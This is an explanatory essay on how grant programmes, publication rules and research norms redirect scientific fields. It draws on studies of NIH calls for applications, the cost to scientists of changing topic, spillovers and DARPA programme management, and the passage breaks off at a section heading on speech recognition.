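# How much funders, venues and norms can redirect a research field

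## What redirecting a research field means and how it is measured

Governments, philanthropists, conferences and journals often try to change what a whole research field works on. A health agency may want more work on a neglected disease. A government may want fewer experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Some people now want artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to put a larger share of their effort into making AI systems safe rather than more capable. The means are much the same in each case and include calls for grant proposals, funding bans, rules about what authors must submit, prizes and fellowships. Any such means of steering a field is a *lever*. *Redirection* is a change in what a field studies that would not have happened without the lever.

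The last part of that definition is the hardest to measure. An evaluator can count papers before and after a grant programme but can't observe how many would have appeared without it. Researchers who want money also have good reason to describe their old work in the funder's preferred terms. Estimates of how well an intervention worked depend heavily on how the evaluator handled these two problems.

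### Who sets a field's direction

Individual researchers choose the problems they work on, so anyone who wants to redirect a field has to act through them. Sociologists who observed laboratories for long periods repeatedly found that scientists had wide freedom over what they studied and how. For this reason, Jochen Gläser and Grit Laudel (2016) call researchers "obligatory points of passage" in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy, money and rules change the content of science. A ministry may announce that it wants work on ageing, but a researcher still has to turn that into a problem they can solve with their own laboratory, skills and collaborators. The resulting work often differs from what the ministry had in mind. A researcher who moves to a new topic also faces a *switching cost* in time, skill, equipment and standing, which economists have since tried to measure.

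Peer reviewers add to the inertia. They judge a proposal partly by the applicant's past work, so grants for something new are hard to win. Some researchers therefore quietly start new lines of work with money from an existing grant. Interview studies in Gläser and Laudel's review found that researchers drifted toward mainstream, low-risk and applied topics because they expected reviewers to prefer them. This drift is also a change of direction, even though no funder asked for it.

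Universities have limited influence over what their academics study. Their managers can rarely dismiss academics or tell them which problems to work on. When Australian universities copied the government's performance-based funding formula for internal use, little of the funding reached individual researchers because the universities were short of money.

Journals and conferences mostly don't pay researchers, but they control publication, which researchers want. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is recognition for it, and recognition depends on publication. An editor who changes the conditions for acceptance therefore changes what researchers must do to earn recognition.

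In expensive fields, funders have the strongest outside influence. In *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), the economists Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li distinguish top-down funders, which choose a priority and invite proposals on it, from bottom-up funders, which let applicants propose the topics. ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, worked top-down when its staff spotted a gap in research on semiconductor materials and built a programme around high-voltage devices. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the dominant US funder of biomedical research, works mostly bottom-up, with 178 standing panels that review proposals on topics that scientists choose. It also issues *requests for applications*, sometimes under pressure from Congress, on subjects its officials think researchers have neglected.

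Priorities that shape the design of a research programme can be lost when the programme is carried out. A 2014 study by Pittens and colleagues, discussed by Gläser and Laudel, found that patient groups strongly influenced the design of research programmes, but their priorities disappeared once the programmes were running because the patients had no part in that phase.

### Internal logic against money and rules

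A long tradition holds that outside pressure of this kind cannot do much good. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared the community of scientists to an economy of independent producers. He thought it was impossible and nonsensical to try to guide science toward social benefit. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, as quoted in Márta Fehér's essay on his views.

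In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature field shares a *paradigm*, roughly a body of accepted achievements, theories and instruments. Researchers use the paradigm to choose problems that they can assume have solutions. A cure for cancer and a lasting peace are Kuhn's examples of pressing problems that often fail this test. A paradigm can even "insulate the community" from socially important problems that nobody can state in its terms. If Kuhn is right, a funder who pays for work on a problem that the field has no tools to attack will mostly get work on nearby problems, presented as if it addressed the funder's.

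Kuhn also thought that scientists follow an unwritten rule against appealing to heads of state or the general public in scientific matters. But the rule concerns who may judge a solution, so a minister can respect it and still fund one topic over another.

Merton made the same separation. His four norms of science are universalism (judging claims by impersonal criteria), "communism" (common ownership of findings), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. They govern how scientists should treat claims and one another but give little guidance on which questions to ask, so Merton is not on Polanyi's side. In a later footnote he allowed that a nation's culture may dispose its scientists toward certain problems, but he insisted that the criteria of validity are not a matter of national taste.

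In his 1938 study of seventeenth-century England, Merton asked why scientists there had turned to certain subjects, and he attributed the change partly to economic and military needs. Steven Shapin points out in *Understanding the Merton Thesis* (1988) that Merton hedged this claim heavily. Merton thought it "by no means certain" that scientists would have spread their interests differently without the outside pressure. In another passage from 1938, which appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he suggested that outside factors may first set the general type of problem, and that the further problems scientists uncover while working on it then explain most short-run shifts of attention. On that view, a lever such as funding might open a topic but have little influence on how research within it develops.

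The opposing expectation is that researchers go where money and rules send them, and Gläser and Laudel partly agree. They conclude that funders can change research content and that "window dressing" by applicants makes the spending less efficient. Beyond that, they found "too few pieces of the puzzle to see even the outline of the picture". They searched by following references from known literature and scanning several major journals for 2010 to 2015, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some studies. Still, strikingly few of the studies they found had examined research content.

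Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programmes that favoured selected technologies. In the Netherlands, the favoured specialties grew faster than the national average. The Canadians treated the programmes as another source of money for what they were already doing. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed the difference partly to the Dutch researchers' lump-sum funding, which let them add new work, whereas the Canadians needed the programme money to keep existing work going. By 2014, when Laudel and Weyer re-examined the Netherlands, researchers no longer had this spare funding, and state priorities could now make non-priority fields disappear. The same kind of programme can thus produce additional research, existing research under a new name or the loss of a neighbouring specialty, depending on how well funded the researchers were beforehand.

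Rules can affect what scientists study even when they carry no funding. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan studied research on the sudden collapse of honey bee colonies. US regulation of insecticides centred on the dose of a single chemical that kills a single bee, and scientists working in that framework largely failed to study the effects of lower doses.

### Rate, direction and the sources of a rise

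The *rate* of research is how much of it people do, and its *direction* is how they divide it among topics. If a field's budget doubles and the number of papers on every topic doubles too, the direction has not changed. A topic's share of the field's output is therefore a better starting point for measuring direction than its raw paper count, though it is not a complete measure.

A rise in research on one topic can have several sources. *Switchers* are established researchers who move to it from another topic. *Entrants* start their careers in it or come from outside the field. *Relabelling* means that researchers describe work they would have done anyway in the terms a funder or venue prefers. Some growth would also have happened anyway because the topic was already growing. Switchers and entrants count as redirection only if the funder, venue or norm being studied brought them to the topic.

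When a topic grows by attracting switchers, other topics in the field lose researchers. Entrants from outside the field need not cause such a loss, but they may take years to train.

There is no sharp line between relabelling and real change, because researchers and funders often negotiate, and the resulting project can be a compromise between what each wanted. Vague field names make the two even harder to tell apart. Bensaude-Vincent, who studied materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, found that researchers working under these umbrella terms remained strongly grounded in their home disciplines. A count of "nanotechnology" papers would have shown a new field growing quickly, even though much of that growth would have come from chemists doing chemistry.

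Restrictions on research can cause *displacement*, in which the restricted work moves to another funder, institution, country or neighbouring topic instead of stopping. Someone who counts only the grants of the agency that imposed the restriction will record a fall, even if the same experiments continue in another country.

### A worked example

Suppose that papers on some topic rise from 100 a year to 160 after a foundation launches a grant programme. The numbers are invented.

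| Source of the 60 extra papers | Papers a year |
| --- | --- |
| Growth that would have come anyway | 20 |
| Old work under a new name | 25 |
| Redirection | 15 |

The number of papers on the foundation's topic grew by 60 percent, but only a quarter of that growth is redirection. If the programme costs $30 million a year, it costs $500,000 per paper counting all 60 extra papers, but $2 million per paper counting only the 15 that were redirected. The programme might still be worth funding at that price, depending on the 15 papers.

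### Comparison topics

In real cases the right-hand column of such a table is unknown, so evaluators usually estimate the growth that would have happened anyway using *difference-in-differences*. They measure the change in the topic the lever targeted and the change in a similar topic it didn't target, then subtract the second from the first. If the targeted topic grew from 100 papers to 160 and the comparison topic grew from 100 to 120 over the same years, the lever's estimated effect is (160 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 40 papers.

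The estimate is 40 papers rather than 15 because subtracting the comparison topic removes the background growth but not the 25 renamed papers. Those papers still carry the right keyword, so they stay in the estimate until someone reads them.

The method also assumes that both topics would have grown by the same amount without the lever, which nobody can check directly. Evaluators usually look at earlier years instead. If the two topics had moved together for a decade before the programme, the assumption is plausible, though a new instrument or a scare in the news could still have lifted one of them at the same time as the programme. The method also requires that the lever not affect the comparison topic. Suppose that switchers wrote 10 of the 15 redirected papers and would otherwise have written 10 on the comparison topic. That topic then reaches only 110, and the estimate rises to 50, because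 the method counts the same move twice, as a gain for the target topic and as a loss for the comparison topic.

Azoulay and Li recommend that funders compare fields as well as individual scientists. A funder that concentrates on applied diabetes research could compare new clinical trials in diabetes with those in similar disease areas. Their reason is that a grant may let one scientist publish ahead of a rival with the same idea. Comparing funded with unfunded scientists would then show a large effect, even though the field would have had the result anyway.

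A comparison group can overturn a conclusion about a policy's effect. In 1989 Spain began raising the salaries of academics who published enough articles in international journals. Publications rose, and in 2003 Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues credited the scheme, having ruled out research spending and the number of researchers as explanations. Osuna and colleagues later found that output had risen by a similar amount among researchers the scheme did not cover. Brunet and Dubois likewise compared embryonic stem cell research in France, where a bioethics law restricted it, with the same research in Britain.

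When a policy applies to everybody at once, a good comparison may not exist. Norway introduced a national publication indicator in 2004, and by 2012 the "publication points" it awarded had risen by 82 percent. Over the same period, research funding rose by 37 percent, research staff rose by 21 percent, and officials changed the indicator. Aagaard and colleagues argued that these factors could not fully explain the increase. They may be right, but Gläser and Laudel had good reason to doubt how much of the increase could be attributed to the indicator.

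### What keyword and citation counts miss

Another limit of the Spanish and Norwegian studies is that they measured publishing, not what the papers were about. Most evaluators who track topics count keywords, because it is easy. But after a funder announces a priority, more researchers will use its keywords, whether or not their research has changed. Keyword searches also miss older work that went by another name, which makes the topic's growth look steeper than it was.

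Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, so a topic can gain citations without anyone new working on it. Citation habits also vary between fields. Surveys that ask scientists how a policy affected them are not much better, because the answers record the scientists' own theories about the policy. Long interviews and observation in laboratories can show what the research contains, but only for a few laboratories at a time. Gläser and Laudel think the deeper problem is that there is no general language for describing research content. Words like "applied" or "mainstream" are too coarse to show that a method has died out.

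Azoulay and Li warn that any outcome funders track also becomes an incentive, and they cite Chinese patent-promotion policies that seem to have led people to patent unimportant work. They suggest collecting several measures at once. Genetics allows better measurement than most fields, because researchers can use the sequence data attached to papers to follow work on a particular gene through to clinical trials and diagnostic tests, whatever terms the papers use.

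### Famous successes

People who defend a way of funding science tend to cite its successes, which leaves out the projects that achieved less. Azoulay and Li open with two successes: Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that grew out of decades of NIH-funded research, and the RSA algorithm, an encryption method that Ronald Rivest and colleagues developed with a US National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity". They then add that many other projects from the same agencies failed outright or brought only small gains.

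The bias can make grant calls look effective when they have no effect. Suppose a hundred calls have no effect, and each call's topic has a 3 percent chance of taking off soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. About three topics will take off, and people will remember those three. Gleevec and RSA are also weak evidence for steering because the funders set no conditions about usefulness and had not asked for either result.

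The NIH's promotion of genetics is closer to a real case of steering. In 1958 it created a review panel for the subject, whose members organised symposia and set research standards, and within 20 years applications had grown roughly tenfold. But the structure of DNA had recently been discovered, and genetics would surely have grown a good deal without a panel. Without a comparison field, nobody can say how much of the tenfold rise was due to the panel. Funders seldom collect the data that would help, such as what happened to rejected applicants, and Azoulay and Li suspect that some science officials find well-chosen anecdotes politically safer than a careful evaluation.

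## Targeted grants and the cost of changing topic

The simplest way to redirect researchers is to pay them to work on a chosen subject. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), staff pick the subject, publish a request for applications (RFA) that sets out research objectives, and reserve money that only applicants to that call can win. In one call under its Roadmap programme, NIH planned to commit up to $25 million in fiscal year 2010 if it received enough good applications. Most other applicants compete in the open channel, where they can propose almost anything that fits NIH's mission of improving health.

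Standing panels judge open applications, but NIH convenes a separate panel for each RFA. Rejected applicants can't revise their proposal and resubmit it to the same RFA, though they can submit it as an open application. NIH also issues "program announcements", which name a topic but usually have no money set aside.

The separate panel partly avoids the caution of ordinary peer reviewers. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used RFAs for high-risk science that "may suffer in peer review of unsolicited applications", and to open up neglected fields. Other NIH staff described filling "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants.

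Congress also has some influence, because its spending bills often include "soft earmarks", or requests for research on particular topics. Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, found that the diseases Congress named often became the focus of grants awarded through RFAs. Lobbying by disease groups was a major cause of these requests. This may be less harmful than it sounds, because the lobbying tended to favour diseases that imposed a heavy burden and offered good scientific opportunities.

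NIH staff also tend to broaden what Congress asks for. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress requested research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens". The same call covered many drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses, so a scientist with no interest in Zika could still apply.

### The price of a small change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. He studied 453 requests for applications (RFAs) from 2006 to 2009, which varied both in the money they offered and in how close they were to each scientist's past work. The more often scientists apply to distant RFAs when the money is good, the less it must cost to get them to switch.

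To measure closeness, Myers borrowed the algorithm that PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature, uses to suggest related articles. The algorithm gives each topic in a document a weight, which rises with how heavily the document uses the topic and falls with how common the topic is in the literature. For documents *a* and *b*, the score is

similarity(*a*, *b*) = sum over topics of (weight in *a* × weight in *b*)

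Each weight includes the square root of one over the topic's frequency, so multiplying two papers' weights for a topic gives a factor of one over the frequency. If the papers use two shared topics equally heavily, one that appears in one document in 10,000 adds a hundred times as much to their score as one that appears in one document in 100. Two papers on the same obscure receptor therefore count as close, while two that both mention DNA may not.

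Myers then modelled each scientist's decision about whether to apply to each call. The estimating equation is roughly

chance of applying = *σ* × similarity + *φ* × money on offer + *δ* × expected rivals + other factors

The equation includes the expected number of rivals because a large call attracts more applicants, which makes it less attractive to each of them. Ignoring this would underestimate how much scientists care about money. Myers couldn't observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so he estimated the number. He first predicted every scientist's chance of applying from similarity, money and the call's other features. For each call, he then added up the predicted chances of everyone except the scientist in question and put that total back into the equation.

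Accounting for rivals made a large difference to the estimated effect of money. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers reports one version of the model that covers 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The average chance of applying was about 5.5 in 10,000, which implies some 11,000 applications. A call with one standard deviation more money raised that chance by 2.4 in 10,000 when Myers ignored rivals, and by 4.1 in 10,000 when he included them. One standard deviation more similarity between the scientist and the call raised it by 17.5 in 10,000, more than four times as much.

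Most scientists treat most calls as irrelevant to them, and similarity has most of its effect among the scientists closest to a call. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The "elasticity of science" of the title is the effect of money divided by the effect of similarity, with both in percentage terms. *The Economics of Science* (Myers 2024), a set of lecture slides, puts it at about 0.1. A scientist offered 10 percent more expected funding will therefore accept work that is about 1 percent less similar to their previous work. To get a change of one standard deviation in similarity, a funder has to offer about four times the money. The two figures are consistent, since quadrupling the money is a 300 percent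 increase, and a tenth of that is a 30 percent drop in similarity.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals. The fourfold increase is what it takes to get the scientist to accept the immunodeficiency project instead of the dengue one.

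The dollar figure for this comes from an earlier draft. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reprints the draft's abstract, puts the price at a fourfold increase in funding, or "an extra $1 million per year". The appendix to the published article keeps the fourfold figure. In the published abstract, Myers writes only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

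### What moving fifty scientists would cost

At the draft's price, moving 50 scientists by one standard deviation would cost an extra $50 million a year, or $200 million over four years. The extra cost is similar using the published multiple. In one of Myers's samples, the average award cost about $400,000 in its first year and about $1.9 million over its full life. Quadrupling the first-year amount would add $1.2 million per scientist, or $60 million a year for all 50. Quadrupling the full-life amount would add about $287 million in total.

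These are prices for typical scientists, and a funder can be more selective. NIH had roughly 140,000 potential applicants, so many topics probably have a few dozen people who already do related work and would switch for much less money. But their work would also change less. A funder who fills a programme cheaply should suspect that it has mostly paid people who were already doing something similar.

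This calculation also doesn't account for scientists who would have changed topic without the money. If 10 of the 50 were already planning to switch, the $50 million a year redirects only 40 people, and the annual cost per redirected scientist rises from $1 million to $1.25 million.

Myers also checked the size of switching costs with an argument based on free entry. Without such costs, scientists would apply to any call that paid better than the open channel until the advantage disappeared. Any remaining advantage must therefore compensate them for something, presumably the cost of switching. Applications to RFAs were in fact more likely to succeed, and the awards were about 8 percent larger than open awards in the same research area. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, RFA awards were 12 to 22 percent larger, depending on whether he counted the whole grant or only its first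 year.

This second argument is weaker if scientists dislike the topics of RFAs for reasons unrelated to distance, as they may. If NIH uses RFAs to fill gaps, it will tend to choose topics that scientists have avoided, perhaps because the problems are dull or too hard. Part of the premium would then pay them to put up with the topic, and the estimated switching cost would be too high. Myers did find that NIH didn't seem to aim its RFAs at topics that were already "hot", so existing enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the applications.

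Changing topic can require new laboratory equipment, and single pieces routinely cost more than $100,000. Skill in one area also affects which ideas a scientist can find and judge, and scientists have preferences about the kind of work they do. Myers's estimate combines all of these factors, so it can't be used to determine whether a funder should offer equipment, retraining or a bigger budget.

### What the calls produced

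Targeted grants might still be worth their high cost if they led to good research. Myers compared 4,949 applications to RFAs with 29,488 open applications to estimate how winning each kind of grant affected an applicant's publications. With a full set of controls, winning either kind raised the average impact factor of a scientist's publications by about 7 percent. A journal's impact factor measures how often other papers cite its recent articles. RFA grants also led to at least as many publications as open grants.

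In the 2018 draft, Myers concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar at current levels. In the published article, he was more favourable to targeted calls, writing that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost. Both conclusions are based on publications, so they don't show whether the calls brought anyone closer to a vaccine or a treatment.

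RFAs mostly attracted established researchers. In these data, about 20 percent of RFA applicants counted as new investigators, compared with 26 percent of applicants to open competitions. So the RFAs worked mainly by getting established researchers to change topic, and a funder who wanted to bring in new investigators would probably need another method, such as fellowships.

It is less clear whether the researchers who switched topics stayed with the new ones. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) reported in a commentary on the 2018 draft that many went back to their old interests when the award ended. Myers says in his 2024 slides that the changes of direction persist. The slides are better evidence because Myers wrote them himself, after the article was published. But his appendix follows publications for only five years after the award decision, and a grant often runs for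 four of those, so "persist" here means roughly that researchers did not drop the new topic as soon as the grant ended.

Myers cautions that his estimates describe calls as NIH used them in those years, when each one needed only a small number of applicants. A programme meant to move a tenth of a field to a new topic would soon run out of scientists already working close to it. After that, each additional scientist would presumably cost more.

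### The pivot penalty

Myers estimated what scientists want in return for changing topic. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) used 25.8 million papers from across the sciences to study how well scientists' papers do after such a change. It defined the size of a pivot as one minus the cosine similarity between a paper's references and those in the author's earlier work.

Cosine similarity treats each set as a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite virology journals 3 times, immunology journals 4 times and computer science journals not at all. A new paper cites virology 4 times and immunology 3 times. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, which are both 5, gives 24/25, or 0.96. The pivot is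 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04, so the researcher has barely moved. If the new paper instead cites virology 3 times and computer science 4 times, the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, and the pivot is 0.64. A paper whose references don't overlap with the earlier ones at all has a pivot of 1.

Hill and colleagues then looked at which papers became hits, meaning those among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, those closest to their author's earlier work, 7.4 percent were hits, over three times the 2.2 percent rate for papers with the largest pivots.

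Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing topic even when they compared papers by the same author, so a tendency for weaker researchers to switch more often doesn't fully explain the gap. The penalty also appeared across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, kinds of collaboration and funding contexts. The funding result matters most for grant-makers, because it suggests that funding a change of topic doesn't remove the penalty.

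Comparing authors with themselves doesn't rule out the possibility that they change topic just when they have run out of good ideas, in which case their next paper would have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied outside events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a penalty in those cases too.

In early 2020 many scientists wanted to work on COVID-19, but few had done similar research. In a 2021 version of the study, 87.1 percent of the scientists who published in 2020 had no earlier paper in the body of work on which COVID-19 research drew. Those who had contributed most to that work had a 50.1 percent chance of writing at least one COVID-19 paper, nearly eight times the average of a little over 6 percent.

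The pandemic drew researchers from many fields into a new topic within months, but the pivot penalty was also severe for COVID-19 papers. A funder can't reproduce these conditions, since nobody needed persuading that the problem was urgent. The case suggests that a lack of relevant experience holds scientists back even when they are very willing to change topic.

### Lost skill or lost standing

If pivoting papers get fewer citations because they are worse, a funder who pays for pivots gets weaker research. But if the reason is that readers don't know the author, the research may be fine and the loss mostly hurts the author's career.

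Some of the penalty is surely of the second kind. A virologist who writes a paper in economics has no former students there, no co-authors who will mention the paper and no invitations to the right seminars. Established researchers can also make it hard for outsiders to enter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al.) found that after scientists died early, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into theirs. The deaths had not changed the newcomers' skills, so something other than skill had been keeping them out. Grants are not the only remedy, since prizes seem to have drawn researchers to topics without extra NIH money.

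Other findings suggest that the loss is real. Hill and colleagues found that papers involving larger pivots made less use of established combinations of earlier knowledge, as one would expect from people who don't know an area well. These papers were also less likely to be published. In patents, Hill and colleagues found that inventors who moved further from their earlier work had less impact on the market. Reviewers' prejudice could explain the lower publication rate, but it is a poor explanation for the patent result, because buyers of a device rarely care what its inventor used to work on.

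Both effects are probably present, and lost skill probably accounts for a substantial part, but citation data can't show the proportions. Either way, scientists who expect their next paper to do worse after changing topic have good reason to ask for more money before they write it, which helps to explain the high price in Myers's study.

Still, the penalty is a weaker argument against steering than it seems, because Hill and colleagues compared papers by researchers who changed topic with papers by researchers who didn't, whatever their topic. A funder who thinks a topic is badly neglected should compare a paper by a researcher who moves to it with no paper on that topic at all. A competent first study of an unexamined problem can be worth more than another excellent study of a popular one, even if it gets fewer citations.

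The penalty also seems inconsistent with Myers's finding that RFA grants were as productive as open ones. The probable explanation is that small pivots carry little penalty, and RFAs mostly drew applicants who already worked close to the topic. If so, funders shouldn't expect the same productivity from a programme that draws researchers from distant topics.

Switching costs may even do some good. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled scientists who divide their time between a technology that people want now and an alternative that they may want later. A scientist who improves the alternative earns nothing from it at first, and by the time demand shifts, somebody else may have improved it further and taken the reward. Society benefits no matter who collects the reward, so scientists work on the alternative less than would be best for society,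 and the gap widens as competition gets stronger.

Myers notes that the difficulty of switching fields can also be useful, because it keeps some scientists in unfashionable fields that may become valuable later. If a funder made switching very easy, researchers might crowd into whatever was popular that year.

### Where the results turn up

Even when scientists do the work a funder asked for, the benefits may go to a different problem. Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied how patenting changes when NIH spends more on a disease. They divided NIH research into areas defined by disease, scientific approach and year, such as the genetic basis of Alzheimer's disease in one year.

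NIH may spend more on areas with better prospects, so a simple comparison between areas would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues got around this by using a quirk in the funding rules. Reviewers give each application a numerical score, but NIH funds applications by rank. Two applications with the same score can have different ranks, depending on what else the reviewers saw, so NIH may fund only one of them. As a result, some areas receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

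An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more patents by private firms, half of them for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to fund. Each additional patent therefore cost about $4.3 million overall, or $8.7 million if we count only patents for the intended disease. The extra patents don't seem to have displaced others, since firms that patented more in one area did not patent less elsewhere.

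These spillovers differ from relabelling because nobody misdescribed the research. A discovery about how cells grow may be useful for several illnesses. The spillovers are welcome for NIH as a whole. A patient group that lobbies for one disease might be less pleased, though its members also benefit from what NIH spends on other diseases.

The US Department of Energy gives small firms much narrower instructions, and the results still spread. Its grants, of roughly $150,000 to $1 million or more, go to firms that propose to invent something on a list of topics. *The Economics of Science*, an earlier set of lecture slides (Myers, 2023), describes a study of these grants by Myers and Lauren Lanahan. Some states top up the federal award by 25 to 100 percent, so technologies that happened to attract firms in those states received extra money for reasons unrelated to their merits. Myers and Lanahan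 used these top-ups to estimate what each extra $1 million produced.

| How closely the patent matched the funded topic | Extra patents per $1 million | Share | Cost per patent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High match | 1.10 | 37% | $908,000 |
| Medium match | 1.17 | 40% | $852,000 |
| Low match | 0.67 | 23% | $1,496,000 |
| All patents | 2.94 | 100% | $340,000 |

Only 37 percent of the extra patents closely matched what the department had asked for. Grant winners produced about a quarter of the extra patents, and other inventors produced the rest. One winner, Subsurface Insights, was first funded to monitor contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat in aquifers. Myers and Lanahan also found that tracing the effects through citations alone would have missed about half of the spillovers.

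Patents are more common for work that somebody can sell, so neither study provides much evidence about topics with no commercial use. But both suggest that funders have more control over what researchers start with than over where the results end up.

### Proposals written to fit

Researchers can also take targeted money without changing their research much. For *The Art of Getting Funded*, Grit Laudel (2006) interviewed physicists in Germany and Australia about how they adapted to their funding. Some kept their line of work and described it in terms funders favoured, while others changed the research itself to suit the money. In *What's Special about Basic Research?*, Jane Calvert (2006) argued that scientists use the term "basic research" flexibly, in ways that help them win prestige and resources.

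Such interviews show that tailoring happens but not how common it is. Scientists may exaggerate their independence by claiming they fooled the funder, or play down the tailoring because it sounds dishonest. Tailoring also often redirects only part of the work, as in a proposal with two new experiments and eight old ones.

Text-based measures can't fully solve the problem. If a scientist rewrites an application in the language of a call, an algorithm will record a bigger move away from their old papers than the experiments justify. Papers published after the award are a better check because the scientist no longer has to please that panel, which is one reason Myers's follow-up of later papers is useful. The software can also misclassify words. When Myers ran his article's abstract through the US National Library of Medicine's indexing tool, it filed "elasticity" under the mechanical property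 of materials.

### Alzheimer's disease after 2015

The growth in NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease was a far larger shift in priorities than any single funding call. In 2015 the agency spent roughly $0.6 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias. By 2020, after Congress had repeatedly increased the funding, it was spending nearly $3 billion a year.

This more than quadrupled the budget, but that differs from Myers's fourfold offer to each scientist because NIH could spend the money on many more grants of ordinary size. More grants would still make the topic more attractive, because scientists care about their chance of winning as well as the amount. If that chance rises from 10 to 20 percent, an applicant's expected funding doubles even though grants stay the same size.

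The National Institute on Aging, which leads Alzheimer's research at NIH, improved applicants' odds by funding Alzheimer's applications that ranked too low to win money on other subjects. It also sought people outside the field by letting scientists who already held NIH grants on other topics apply for a supplement to add some work on Alzheimer's. A supplement makes switching easier because the scientist keeps the laboratory, the staff and the main grant while trying out the new topic.

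It also makes relabelling easy. A biologist who studies how cells clear damaged proteins could add a few experiments on a protein involved in dementia and otherwise carry on much as before. That might be a productive way into the field or a way to pay existing staff, and NIH's spending totals would be the same either way. NIH sorts grants into disease categories largely by mining the text of project descriptions, so a change of wording alone can move a grant into the Alzheimer's total.

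The totals also don't show how many recipients were new to the disease or how many kept working on it. An evaluator could find out by comparing recipients' publications before the grant with their publications several years later, and doing the same for applicants who narrowly missed out. But this would still be a weak test of commitment for grants made while the budget was rising, because researchers could expect more money if they stayed.

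The speed of the increase may have mattered too. NIH's whole budget had doubled over five years around the turn of the century. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay on the results in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept rising after 1999 but did not accelerate rapidly. It argues that people and facilities take time to expand, so a sudden surge partly raises costs, and laboratories then suffer when the growth slows. That doubling was meant to increase the rate of research in general. A surge into a single disease draws on a much smaller pool of people with the right skills, so the bottleneck would probably be tighter.

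## DARPA programmes and shared benchmarks

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, sends programme managers out to find scientists, whereas NIH publishes a topic and waits for them to apply. DARPA's managers are mostly scientists and engineers on loan from universities and companies for a few years, and they have wide freedom over whom to fund. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) describes how these managers worked between 1992 and 2008, based mainly on fifty interviews with managers, academics and companies involved in four computer-chip technologies.

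### How a programme manager steers

A DARPA programme manager first looks for a goal. Military officers stationed at DARPA explain what the armed forces need, and leading scientists suggest what might be possible. The manager then funds several researchers whose work is relevant to the goal, sometimes backing rival approaches. The researchers have to present their results to one another at workshops. If the idea looks good, DARPA's support helps persuade companies and other agencies to invest, and DARPA moves on to other projects.

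One DARPA manager told Fuchs about funding research on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought a graph with two data points. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied, and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same thing, and gave Meyerson about $2 million. Another researcher in the programme, Eugene Fitzgerald, never co-authored a paper or shared a patent with Meyerson. At first the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing.

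This kind of steering avoids most of the switching costs that Myers measured, because hardly anybody has to change topic. But IBM was interested in silicon-germanium before DARPA approached it, and DARPA's main contribution may have been to get IBM to take its own idea seriously. A DARPA manager said that the grant "was the validation for IBM to spend their own money", though DARPA managers are hardly neutral judges of their agency's influence. Fuchs also had no comparison group of similar technologies that DARPA had ignored.

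DARPA managers can stop funding a team that falls behind. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, required every proposal to state its milestones and "mid-term exams". Tony Tether, who took over in 2001, made funding depend on "go/no-go" reviews, typically held after six to nine months. In one programme on optical communication inside chips, teams had nine months to demonstrate working devices before a two-year second phase.

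Tether also made many universities and start-ups join teams led by large companies. Universities' share of DARPA funding fell by nearly half while the total stayed constant, and computer scientists protested. Fuchs found that the managers still worked in much the same way but now mostly coordinated companies. One professor complained that the companies at the workshops were "all doing the same thing".

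*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, examines when the DARPA model works. It argues that managers need real authority to design programmes, choose projects and change them midway. It also argues that the model suits only research that serves a definite mission, in a technology with most of its improvement still ahead, where existing institutions are failing to develop good ideas. Speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s met these conditions fairly well, and DARPA tried to steer it twice.

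### The first speech programme

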